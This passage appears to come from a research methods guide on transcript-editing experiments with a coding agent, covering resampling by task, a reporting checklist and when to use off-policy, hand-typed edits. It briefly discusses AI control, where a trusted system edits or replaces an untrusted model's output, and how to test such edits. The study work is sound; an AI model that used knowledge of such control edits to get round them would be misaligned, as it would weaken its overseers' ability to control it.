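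If several transcripts come from the same coding task, the researcher should resample whole tasks rather than individual transcripts. When transcripts can be grouped at several levels, the researcher should resample the largest units whose members share something. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a study with 288 starting points from 144 tasks and three runs per arm from each starting point, and they would resample by task. They estimate that the study could detect differences of 8 to 10 points, but they have not run it.

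Resampling by transcript doesn't make up for having very few transcripts. Bowyer and colleagues found that both bootstrap intervals and intervals adjusted for grouping were too narrow when data were scarce. They recommend Bayesian models, which can estimate the variation between groups directly. With 20 transcripts, a report can also easily include all 20 differences. In this example, no transcript has an effect near the average of 14 points, so it would be more useful to find out what the four strongly affected transcripts have in common.

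### What to report

A reader should be able to judge the result without asking for the data. The report on a study like this should include:

- the model, sampling settings and harness, and whether any hidden reasoning was present
- how the researcher chose the transcripts, and how many came from each task
- the exact wording of every typed sentence, and the rule for sorting the agent's own comments
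- the number of comments drawn and kept, since keeping 100 out of 2,000 makes an arm less typical than keeping 600
- the number of runs and deletions in every arm, including runs that crashed or timed out
- how closely the restored environment matched the original run
- the perplexity of each typed sentence and its rank among the agent's own comments
- the answers about authorship and the number of reversals, for each arm
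- the main comparison, chosen in advance, with its interval and the unit of resampling.

The conclusion should be no broader than the study. For the single-transcript version, it could be: "In this transcript, replacing a typed self-critical comment with a typed calm one reduced deletions by 14 points (95% interval 2 to 26), and two comparisons using the agent's own comments found effects in the same direction."

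### When to choose an off-policy edit

Off-policy text is sometimes the only practical choice. If the agent wrote a calm comment once in 100,000 attempts, collecting 100 of them would take about ten million samples. Wang and colleagues note that prefills are attractive because they can put a model into states it rarely reaches by itself. The result then describes how the agent reacts to the off-policy text. There are no calm comments by the agent itself to compare against, so the placebo and the search for reversals become more important.

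An off-policy edit is also right when a developer plans to make the same edit in real use. If the developer wants the harness to replace every self-critical comment with the typed calm sentence, the relevant figure is the full 18-point reduction from the unchanged arm, because any reaction to foreign text would occur in real use too. The same applies to AI control, a safety approach in which a trusted system may edit or replace the output of a model that developers don't trust. If the deployed system will insert text from elsewhere, testing it with resampled text would be a mistake. The test should also run long enough for the agent to encounter the edit several times, since it may react differently to the tenth replacement than to the first.

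Hand-written edits are also useful for a quick first test of many ideas. A researcher can type ten sentences in a few minutes and run each one 20 times, which is faster than drawing and sorting 2,000 comments for each idea. With deletion rates like those in the study, the margin of error on a difference between two arms of 20 runs is about 28 percentage points, so this test can only detect large effects, which are worth retesting with the agent's own comments. A sentence with no visible effect should stay on the list if the idea behind it is plausible, because the agent may have ignored the wording.
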